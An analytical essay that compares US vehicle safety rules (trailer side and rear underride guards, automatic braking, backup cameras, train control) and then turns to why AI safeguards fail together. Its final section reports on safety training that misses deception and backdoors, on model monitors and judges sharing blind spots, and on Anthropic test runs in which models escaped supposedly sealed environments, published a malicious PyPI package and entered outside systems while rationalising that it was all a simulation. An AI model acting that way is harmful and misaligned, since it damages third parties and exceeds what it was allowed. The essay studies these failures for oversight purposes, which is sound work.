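In NHTSA's model, a side guard would have had no benefit in either crash, because both cars were going much faster than 40 mph. Hard braking could have slowed them to 40 mph if it had begun about 1.5 seconds before impact at Williston and 1.3 seconds at Delray Beach. Braking that late would not have prevented the collisions, and nobody has shown that a guard would hold at 74 or 69 mph, but braking and a guard together might have saved both men.

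### What braking tests leave out

Nobody appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 of whether a car's automatic brakes respond to the side of a trailer. The closest American evidence is from 2022, when the motoring organisation AAA tested four popular models against a car-sized target that crossed or turned in front of them. All four hit it in every run. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, has since added crossing traffic to its braking tests, which gives carmakers a reason to improve. But its target is also the size of a car, so a good result does not show that the system would recognise a trailer with a metre of open space beneath it.

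IIHS's current test uses a semitrailer only to check whether the car warns the driver. The braking trials use passenger-car and motorcycle targets, so a vehicle can earn the top rating without showing that it would brake for a trailer. In October 2026, IIHS applied this test to cargo vans and heavy pickups for the first time, and nine of the eleven models were rated marginal or poor (IIHS, 2026). Several gave no warning and did not slow in most of the motorcycle trials. These results are weak evidence about ordinary cars, which generally do better, but they show how much performance can depend on the shape of the target.

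The federal rule for cars has the same limit. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic braking for pedestrians and for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, so a carmaker can comply with a system that doesn't brake for a trailer crossing the road. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year by reducing the two kinds of crash it covers.

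### Compliance dates that move

Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But the pledge concerned low-speed braking, and NHTSA pointed out that the vast majority of deaths happen above 25 mph, faster than the speeds the pledge covered.

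The 2024 rule is much more demanding. It requires brakes to activate at speeds of up to 90 mph, and gave large carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply and small ones a year longer. Litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers "in limbo" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The original dates stand until NHTSA issues a final rule.

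A delay for this reason makes some sense, because a car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway can cause a crash. But the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "unnecessary". Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group found it especially confusing because the same department was speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

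The rule for heavy trucks is further behind. Congress ordered it in the 2021 infrastructure act, and the legal deadline has passed, according to Trucksafe. The agencies published a proposal in July 2023 and planned a final rule for January 2025. FreightWaves' *FMCSA pumps the brakes on new trucking regulations* reported that they would instead issue a revised proposal that December. By the following summer the target was July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*. The revised proposal does not appear to have come out by early December.

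No date has been set for trucks to comply with an automatic emergency braking requirement. NHTSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) would require the first group of vehicles to comply from the first 1 September at least three years after a final rule. If NHTSA published the final rule in the middle of 2027, those vehicles would have to comply from September 2030.

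Even when a rule takes effect on time, it takes many years for most vehicles on the road to meet it. The average American car is more than twelve years old. If the car rule takes effect in 2031, millions of cars built before it will still be in use in the 2040s. A trailer sold in 2027 and kept for NHTSA's average of 15.25 years would retire in 2042. For most of that time, it would share the road with cars that never had to meet the standard.

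### When waiting is worth it

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains when to delay an investment that is hard to reverse by comparing the opportunity to invest to a financial option. Anyone who invests today gives up the chance to learn more first. That chance is valuable only if new information could change the decision, and the investor has to weigh it against what the investment would have earned in the meantime. With a safety rule, the losses from waiting include deaths, which are as irreversible as the spending.

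On NHTSA's figures, evidence about how well brakes would work could not have changed the decision on guards. Guards had to save at least 106 lives a year to break even. With 89 deaths a year, they could save at most 86, even if every crash were slow enough for guards to work and braking prevented none. If the agency trusted those figures, it had reason to reject guards without waiting to see how well brakes would work.

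Waiting makes more sense if the true numbers are close to the break-even point, which is 74 to 87 lives a year with NHTSA's trailer share corrected. Suppose that 140 people die each year, 63 percent of them in crashes at or below 40 mph. Guards would then save about 86 lives. If braking avoided 30 percent of the crashes without changing the mix of speeds, guards would save only 60, which is below the break-even point. If braking also slowed the remaining crashes so that 90 percent were at or below 40 mph, guards would again save about 86. In this range, the performance of brakes could determine whether guards break even, and it would be reasonable to find out before spending $1 billion a year.

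But to get the information, somebody has to drive cars with automatic braking at the side of a trailer, or a realistic dummy of one, at several speeds and in the dark. NHTSA and IIHS already run braking tests, and IIHS already has a semitrailer in its programme. Such trials would cost little compared with either safeguard.

NHTSA could also start a guard rule and still be able to stop it later. Under the timetable in the Stop Underrides Act 2.0, no company would have to buy a guard until three and a half years after the law passed. If brakes turned out to be good enough in the meantime, the agency could postpone the rule or withdraw it, as it now proposes to postpone the braking rule. Manufacturers would have to spend money on designs and tooling well before the deadline, and would lose it if the agency changed its mind, but that loss would be far smaller than the cost of guards for a whole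 year's trailers.

NHTSA has never stated how well cars must brake for trailers before guards become unnecessary, or when it would stop waiting for them to do so, which leaves the wait for guards indefinite. Each delay to the braking rules prolongs that wait without anyone having to make a decision about guards. Meanwhile, comparisons between the two safeguards unfairly favor future brakes, because only the AngelWing guard's limits are on record.

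NHTSA rejected this kind of waiting when it required automatic braking on cars. It wrote that leaving adoption to the market "would lead to deaths and injuries that could be avoided". It had stronger grounds to act in that case, because Congress had ordered it to and many more lives were at stake. But it could at least set a date by which new cars must reliably brake for the side of a trailer, and commit to reconsidering side guards if they do not.

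## What closed comparable gaps

Cars slide under the backs of trailers as well as the sides, and federal rules now require most new trailers to have a rear guard that can stop a car traveling at 35 mph. NHTSA wrote those rules even though the same trade groups that oppose side guards complained about the cost. Rear-view cameras in cars and systems that automatically stop trains are also required, although officials calculated that the costs of each would exceed its benefits.

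### Rear guards from 1952 to 1998

The weak rear-guard rule in force when Jayne Mansfield died dated from 1952. The commission that issued it could regulate trucking companies but not trailer makers, so it could not compel the makers to supply technical data, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (1999).

After NHTSA withdrew its first proposal in 1971, it paid researchers in Arizona to crash Chevrolet Impalas and Volkswagen Rabbits into guards on a simulated trailer. The researchers concluded that guards had to be bigger and stronger. In January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president, the agency proposed a new standard that it expected to add $50 to the cost of a vehicle. Trade groups put the figure at $127 and said the guards would save few lives. Reagan chose Raymond Peck, a former coal lobbyist, to run NHTSA, and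 under Peck the agency dropped the proposal, ProPublica reports.

NHTSA returned to the idea in the early 1990s. In April 1994 the trailer makers' association, TTMA, published a voluntary practice with the same dimensions as the eventual federal standard, but without its requirement that guards absorb energy. NHTSA issued the standard in January 1996, and it took effect two years later. The agency estimated that a compliant guard cost $77 to $96 more than an old one. NHTSA's first estimate, $50 in 1981 dollars, was worth about $86 in 1996, which falls within that range. The industry's estimate of $127 was worth about $220, more than twice as high. The comparison is rough, because the designs may have differed and NHTSA produced both official figures.

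Just before the standard took effect, TTMA asked for more time. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Rear Impact Guards; Rear Impact Protection* (1998). The same notice mentions a letter from IIHS saying the agency had undercounted the lives the rule would save. IIHS wanted this resolved before NHTSA made decisions about single-unit trucks and side guards. NHTSA met the institute's staff and adjusted its data collection, but they were still arguing about undercounting in 2023.

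The 1996 rule closed only part of the gap. It exempted single-unit trucks, as Trailer/Body Builders' *Underriding Evidence* (2001) notes, and it did not cover trailers already on the road. The American Trucking Associations estimated that fitting those trailers with new guards would cost more than $1 billion. The Federal Highway Administration could not check that figure and decided against a retrofit rule, calling the obstacles to getting the data it needed "essentially insurmountable".

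It is also unclear how many lives the new guards saved. *The Effectiveness of Underride Guards for Heavy Trailers* (Allen, 2010), a study for NHTSA, found no national decline in deaths from crashes into the backs of tractor-trailers. The national database does not record a trailer's model year, so Allen compared old and new trailers in two states that had this information. Deaths were 27 percent lower with the new guards in Florida and 83 percent lower in North Carolina, but neither result was statistically significant. With the new guards, trailers entered the passenger compartment more often when the car hit a corner than when it hit the centre, and this difference was statistically significant.

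### Crash tests that trailer makers wanted to pass

IIHS began crashing Chevrolet Malibus into the backs of parked trailers in 2010. The weakest guard in the first round, on a Hyundai trailer, met the US standard but broke when the car hit its centre at 35 mph. In 2011 IIHS petitioned NHTSA for a tougher standard.

By 2013 IIHS had tested trailers from the eight largest manufacturers. All eight guards now met a 2007 Canadian standard that required about twice the strength where the guard joins its supports. All of them stopped the car in the full-width test, and seven did when half the car's width overlapped the trailer. When the overlap was only 30 percent, only the guard from the Canadian maker Manac held. ProPublica's statement that all but one of the eight guards "collapsed catastrophically" fits only this hardest test. IIHS traced the difference to the guards' vertical supports, which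 were on average 28 inches from the trailer's edge on most designs and 18 inches on Manac's.

Several makers redesigned their guards and asked for retests. IIHS's *On guard* (2014) reports that a Vanguard guard failed the half-width test twice and passed on the third attempt. In March 2017 IIHS introduced the Toughguard award for trailers that passed all three tests, and five manufacturers qualified at once. Three of them had added supports near the outer edges, and Great Dane had used larger fasteners and a bigger crossbar.

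IIHS (2017) quoted David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, as saying that "other than safety, there was no incentive" for the makers to improve. Andy Young, a lawyer and truck driver, told ProPublica that the makers were "embarrassed" and worried about bad publicity. Young's explanation fits the timing better, since the makers already knew how their guards were built and changed them after the institute published the results.

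A maker can win the award with a guard it sells only as an option. IIHS's *Truck underride guard ratings* show that Stoughton made its guard standard on box trailers in late 2016 and Utility did the same at the end of 2019. Wabash had offered a guard as an option since early 2016 but made it standard only after November 2024. All eight makers from the 2013 tests now fit a qualifying guard as standard on most or all of their box trailers. Fruehauf became the tenth winner in September 2026, according to IIHS (2026).

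### A rule that most trailers already met

In December 2015 NHTSA proposed adopting the Canadian standard. It had not issued a final rule by November 2021, when Congress ordered it to do so within a year. It issued the rule eight months later. The notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Impact Guards, Rear Impact Protection* (2022), says the work was already "close to completion" when the order came, so Congress probably only sped up the rule.

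By then 94 percent of the new trailers that the rule covered already met it, so most of the improvement had happened without the rule. NHTSA expected it to save about 0.56 lives and prevent 3.5 serious injuries a year. The rule still easily passed a cost-benefit test, with an estimated net benefit of $4.4 million to $6.0 million.

Congress had also asked for protection in crashes with a 30 percent overlap if NHTSA judged that reasonable, and NHTSA decided it was not. It estimated that such a requirement would save 0.75 to 1.5 lives a year, at a cost of $69 million to $215 million per life saved. It also feared that moving the supports outward would weaken the middle of the guard, reducing protection in crashes with more overlap, which are more common. In the full-width test, the Malibu had gone 1,350 mm under the Manac trailer but only 990 mm under a Wabash. Four safety groups asked NHTSA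 to reconsider the rule, and it turned them down in June 2024.

Most large trailer makers therefore voluntarily fit a guard that their regulator considers poor value. They can afford to because the extra hardware is cheap. Based on NHTSA's totals, it costs about $100 to $310 for each trailer that lacked such a guard, less than 1 percent of the price of a $45,000 trailer. Stoughton advertised its stronger guard at no extra cost. The side guard in NHTSA's analysis costs ten to thirty times as much and weighs hundreds of pounds.

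Europe is a useful comparison because its trailer makers had to meet a legal standard but had no award like Toughguard to compete for. On 30 June 2026, Euro NCAP (2026) published crash tests of two common trailers that met Europe's latest standard. Both guards failed at 35 mph, and a car with a five-star rating went underneath. When the same model hit a Toughguard trailer in the United States at that speed, the car's structure protected the occupants as designed. Euro NCAP wants European law to match the American award, which it estimates 70 percent of the latest US trailers would earn. Two trailers are a small sample, and American makers also faced the Canadian rule and lawsuits, so the award can't explain the whole difference.

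Euro NCAP also drove cars with automatic braking at the backs of real trailers. The cars had always detected the standard test target, but several older systems missed some of the trailers. Euro NCAP expects more than 15 years to pass before most cars on the road can avoid a stationary trailer.

### Rear-view cameras

Cameron Gulbransen was two years old when his father accidentally backed over him and killed him in 2002. Public Citizen and other consumer groups campaigned for a law to prevent such deaths, and in 2008 Congress passed one named after Cameron. The law gave the Transportation Department three years to expand the area that drivers must be able to see behind them, according to Public Citizen's *Eliminating cars’ blind spots to save lives*.

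The act let the department set a later deadline if it could not meet the first. The department did so four times, and the law's supporters in Congress blamed White House resistance, Automotive News (2014) reported. Cass Sunstein ran White House regulatory review for part of that time. Safety groups and Cameron's father eventually sued. The department issued the rule on 31 March 2014, one day before a federal appeals court was due to hear the case, according to *Rear Visibility Standard* (2014). All new light vehicles had to comply by May 2018.

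NHTSA put the annual cost of the backup camera rule at $546 million to $620 million, and the benefits it could price at $265 million to $396 million. When it proposed the rule in 2010, the agency expected cameras to save 95 to 112 lives a year. By 2014 it credited the rule with only 13 to 15, partly because it expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. The agency went ahead because the law required a rule, and because it thought its figures missed part of the harm, since many of the victims are small children and the driver is often a parent.

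Sunstein later examined the decision in *Rear Visibility and Some Unresolved Problems for Economic Analysis* (2019) and concluded that the rule was plausibly a success despite the numbers. Cameras also make a car easier to park and drive, a benefit NHTSA had not priced. Car buyers pay for the camera and enjoy that convenience, which helps explain why so many cars had one before the law required it. Trailer buyers get no such convenience from a side guard.

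### Positive train control

Positive train control compares a train's position and speed with the signals and limits ahead, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The NTSB began recommending automatic protection of this kind after two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Railroads installed little of it for decades. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost.

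On 12 September 2008 the driver of a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died. Five weeks later President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

The railroad agency then estimated that the law would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and produce benefits of between $440 million and $674 million. The costs were about 20 times the benefits, a far worse ratio than the six to eight times that NHTSA later calculated for side guards. The agency issued the rule anyway because Congress had already required it.

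Congress extended the deadline in 2015, after railroads warned that they would have to stop running many trains. It gave them until 2018, or 2020 for those that had made enough progress. Five months before the extension, an Amtrak train had derailed on a curve in Philadelphia, killing eight people in a crash that positive train control would have prevented. The last railroads finished in December 2020. By the NTSB's count, the system could have prevented 154 accidents since 1969, in which 305 people died.

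### The lawsuits against Utility and Wabash

A trailer maker that meets every federal standard can still lose a lawsuit. This is explicit in the law, and NHTSA confirmed it in its 1998 notice. Liability could therefore push makers to fit a safeguard that no regulator requires.

In 2019 an Albuquerque jury found Utility Trailer Manufacturing Company negligent over the death of Riley Hein and ordered it to pay nearly $19 million. In its *UTMC Response to NHTSA Information Requests* (2022), Utility said it had taken only one such case to trial, evidently Hein's. But it said the jury had also found that the lack of a side guard was not a design defect, and that the court never entered a final judgment.

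During the lawsuit, a Utility executive testified that the company had never designed a side guard, but by January 2022 it was offering one as an option. It still argued against fitting guards widely. It reported unsatisfactory results in 19 of its 24 trials of the AngelWing guard. On a ramp that simulated a change in grade, the trailer came to a halt. Utility also said the AngelWing's million miles of road experience came from a single trailer on a fixed route. Utility had an obvious interest in these results, but it gave NHTSA the test report, so the agency could check them.

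The trailer makers also tried to agree on a voluntary standard for optional side guards, as they had for rear guards in 1994. They failed, mainly because several feared a guard 22 inches from the ground would hit obstacles.

Lawsuits created little financial pressure. Utility said it had faced about 12 lawsuits over side collisions in 15 years. Losing every case and paying $19 million each time would have cost it an average of about $15 million a year, enough to put AngelWings on roughly 5,000 trailers. Guards on all its trailers would have cost much more, because Utility is one of the largest makers in an industry that NHTSA says builds 260,000 trailers a year. Few crashes lead to a lawsuit. NHTSA's estimate of 89 deaths a year implies more than 1,300 over the same 15 years. If only a tenth of those people died under Utility's trailers, there were about 11 deaths for each lawsuit.

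The Wabash verdict was much larger. In September 2024 a jury in St. Louis awarded $462 million, including $450 million in punitive damages, to the families of two men who died in 2019 when their car went under the back of a Wabash trailer. Wabash objected that the trailer, built in 2004, had met the federal standard of its time, and that the court had not let the jury hear evidence about the driver's blood alcohol level. In March 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to $108 million, leaving a total of about $120 million.

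Even the reduced sum would buy side guards for about 40,000 trailers, so regular awards of that size could change a manufacturer's decision about fitting them. But this case was about the strength of a rear guard, and a company that wanted to avoid another such case would strengthen its rear guards. Wabash made its Toughguard rear guard standard on ordinary box trailers about two months after the verdict. It had already made it standard on refrigerated trailers that June, so the verdict cannot explain the whole change.

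Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from fitting side guards. Utility warned that a guard might deflect a car into other traffic or damage the trailer, injuring people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Those people could sue too. The company also noted that the AngelWing's inventor had no liability insurance for the device as of 2019, so a trailer maker that installed it might have to pay any damages itself.

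### Weighing the explanations

| Gap | Documented by | Closed | Official estimate | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rear guards | 1969 | 1998, new trailers only | $77–96 extra per trailer | NHTSA revived its own proposal |
| Rear guards that fail at 35 mph | 2011 | Mostly by 2022, then by rule | Net benefit of $4–6 million a year | Canadian rule, public tests, then an order from Congress |
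| Rear guards that fail at the corners | 2011 | 2011–2024 by the largest makers; no rule | $69–215 million per life saved | Public tests and an award |
| No view behind cars | Early 2000s | 2018, new vehicles only | Costs 1.4 to 2.3 times benefits | Parents' campaign, law with a deadline, lawsuit |
| Trains that pass red signals | 1969 | 2020 | Costs about 20 times benefits | Chatsworth collision, law with a deadline |

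Cameras and train control became compulsory despite failing the official cost-benefit test, and in both cases Congress had ordered the rule. An order from Congress is therefore the best-supported explanation for why safeguards that fail this test become compulsory. The deadlines had less effect, since the camera rule was three years late and the railroads finished five years late, but the camera deadline gave campaigners grounds to sue. Side-guard campaigners have no such deadline to enforce, because in 2021 Congress ordered only a study and a report.

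Public tests worked well for rear guards, but when IIHS published side-guard tests in 2017, hardly any trailer owners bought side guards. The law already required rear guards on nearly every box trailer, so a test could show that one maker's guard was worse than a rival's, and the fix cost a few hundred dollars at most. No major maker fitted side guards, so none looked worse than the others. Outside ratings of AI models may have the same limitation when no developer has a particular safeguard.

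Low cost made voluntary action possible but did not guarantee it, as the $50 guard of 1981 shows. Disasters had uneven effects. Congress acted within weeks of Chatsworth, but an effective rear-guard standard came 31 years after Mansfield's death. One difference is that Chatsworth killed 25 people at once, while a rail safety bill was before Congress. Side underrides usually kill one or two people at a time, which rarely makes national news.

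These cases are a biased sample, because each was chosen after somebody had at least partly closed the gap. They make orders from Congress look more reliable than they are. NHTSA has yet to finish many of the rules that Congress has ordered, including the one on automatic braking for heavy trucks. Deaths, public tests and a large verdict have also not led to a requirement on side underride. A better study would list all the gaps that investigators had documented by a certain year and follow each one. It could start with the NTSB's recommendations, which the board tracks until it closes them.

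### Mandates that may have been poor value

Closing a gap is not always the best use of money. The NTSB linked 305 deaths to the lack of positive train control, an average of six a year. More than 200 people a year die at American railroad crossings, where positive train control does little to help. Commuter railroads also complained that paying for the system left less money to repair track and bridges. Chatsworth made one kind of accident vivid, and Congress chose the remedy before its own experts had estimated the rule's cost. Sunstein thinks cost-benefit analysis should prevent this kind of decision.

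The official figures may understate the benefits of positive train control. They leave out most of the possible gains from running trains more efficiently, which were too uncertain to count, and a single collision involving toxic chemicals could kill far more people than Chatsworth did. But the benefits would have to be about twenty times the estimate to cover the costs. For side guards, plausible corrections to NHTSA's figures bring costs and benefits close to balance. On the official estimates, side guards are better value than positive train control but worse than rear-view cameras.

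## Where AI safeguards fail together

The safeguards around an AI model can fail together for a single reason, as a car's do in a side underride, although with AI the reason is harder to see. Between January and July 2026, models from the AI company Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Several safeguards failed to prevent this, largely because they all depended on the mistaken assumption that the tests were sealed.

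### What each safeguard is meant to catch

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually combine five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Requests the model should refuse, and harmful actions it might otherwise take |
| Input and output filters | Dangerous requests and answers that get past the training |
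| Monitoring by other models | Harmful steps in a long task, which the monitor blocks at once or flags later from the logs |
| Restricted environment | Actions that would affect anything outside the systems the model is allowed to use |
| Human review | Cases that automated checks flag or cannot judge, and risky actions that need permission |

Only the restricted environment can work without anyone recognising that an action is harmful. The other safeguards depend on the judgement of a person or a model, and most models learn from much the same text. Developers also test models for bad behaviour before release, but they can easily miss failures they did not think to test for.

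### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Safety training is itself a collection of techniques. Dung and Mai compared seven of them, including some that developers use now and some that exist mainly as proposals. They asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
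- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Models collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
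|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards high ratings | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor labels the examples that a stronger model learns from | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour | 2 |
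| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed model explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. They also share five failure conditions, all those listed except cost and collusion. The two that use AI supervisors also risk collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is highly risky. The last condition, dangerous behaviour in new situations, threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

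Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each would cover most of the other's weaknesses. But nobody has shown that debate works for training a leading model. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI look safer in theory but would probably reduce performance more than companies would accept, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding for both.

The analysis is theoretical and gives no probabilities, so it cannot show how often the techniques would fail together. It is also inconsistent in places. The paper's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Neither problem affects the finding about the three cheap techniques, and that finding has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and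 colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training, including human feedback, did not reliably remove the behaviour, even when combined.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring and testing, which they thought might fail in different ways from training. Whether these safeguards do fail differently depends partly on how similar the monitoring model is to the monitored one.

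### How often different models make the same mistake

The simplest way to measure shared errors is to give many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

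Two models can fail together more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still failed together more often than chance predicted after this adjustment. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most, as measured by how much space a file-compression program could save by storing their texts together. This suggests that developers could choose less similar models for a panel without waiting for them to fail.

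More capable models seem to share more errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers, designs and sizes.

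Better models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors overall. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide figures that separate the effects of correlation and error rate. They asked models to pick the better of two answers, using 400 pairs from a general test and 300 from a dataset built for safety training. One panel had five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last two columns below are new calculations from their averages, using the two-safeguard formula given earlier.

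| Panel and test | Average error rate | Correlation of errors | Two judges both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 12% |
| Leading, general | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Open-weight, safety | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 12% |
| Leading, safety | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 8% |

On the general test, two leading models were both wrong much less often than two small ones, even though the leading models' errors were more correlated. But when one leading model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent. On the safety dataset, the leading models were only slightly more accurate, and the higher correlation cancelled out that benefit.

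Part of the correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is counted as making the same mistake. This inflates the correlation most for accurate models, because they make few other errors. If 5 percent of the labels in the general test were wrong and the leading models otherwise erred independently about 3 percent of the time, they would show roughly the correlation in the table. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on a panel of small models, where the effect is much smaller. The true correlation among leading models could be well below 0.56, and the apparent rise with capability could be partly an artefact of wrong labels.

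Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because their outputs can be checked against a reference program. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

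Redundancy still helped, though shared errors made it help less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, but a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

### When one model checks another

These correlations matter most when one model is used to catch another's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

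A reviewer with this bias can look reliable in ordinary tests. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a direct check for software. A developer compares how often the reviewing model misses flaws in the code it will have to review with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If it misses 10 percent of the planted flaws but 30 percent of those made by the model that wrote the code, testing with planted flaws alone would understate its miss rate on that code by a factor of three. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured this across models that write, defend and attack the same software.

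Agreement among several checkers can be misleading too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were correlated enough that the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right. People disagree about the answers to many of these questions, so clearer questions might give better results.

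Voting also does not always beat the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

A weaker checker can be useful if its errors differ from those of stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and small models on the general test. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent on that test, and from 67 to 71 percent on the safety dataset. But three leading models scored 93 percent on the general test, so independent errors do not always make up for lower accuracy.

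Some checks don't rely on a language model's judgement. Ghanem points to programs that analyse code by fixed rules and to mathematical proofs, which don't share a model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. Human reviewers can also add independence, but less if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

### The test with an open internet connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had broken into real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined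 what had gone wrong.

All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Each model's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the environments had a working internet connection.

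The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. About 30 actions into the exercise, the model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It then decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, expecting the fictional target to install it. PyPI is the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software.

Before publishing the package, the model wrote that the site "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that uploading it to the real site would be an attack and "NOT okay", but concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It took more than a thousand further actions to get the package published. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

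The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed the outputs from the run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classed 79 percent of them as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. For example, when security scanners installed the package, the model described them as part of the simulation.

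Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when it was told outright in a message that the system was live on the public internet. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when given three turns earlier.

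The other models reached similar results by different reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional company. An internal research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented this. The model then attacked outside systems.

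Anthropic's explanation changed between its two reports. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had found that the models were reckless and showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. The later account draws on more evidence, but Anthropic was investigating its own products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate separately.

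### Which safeguards shared a cause

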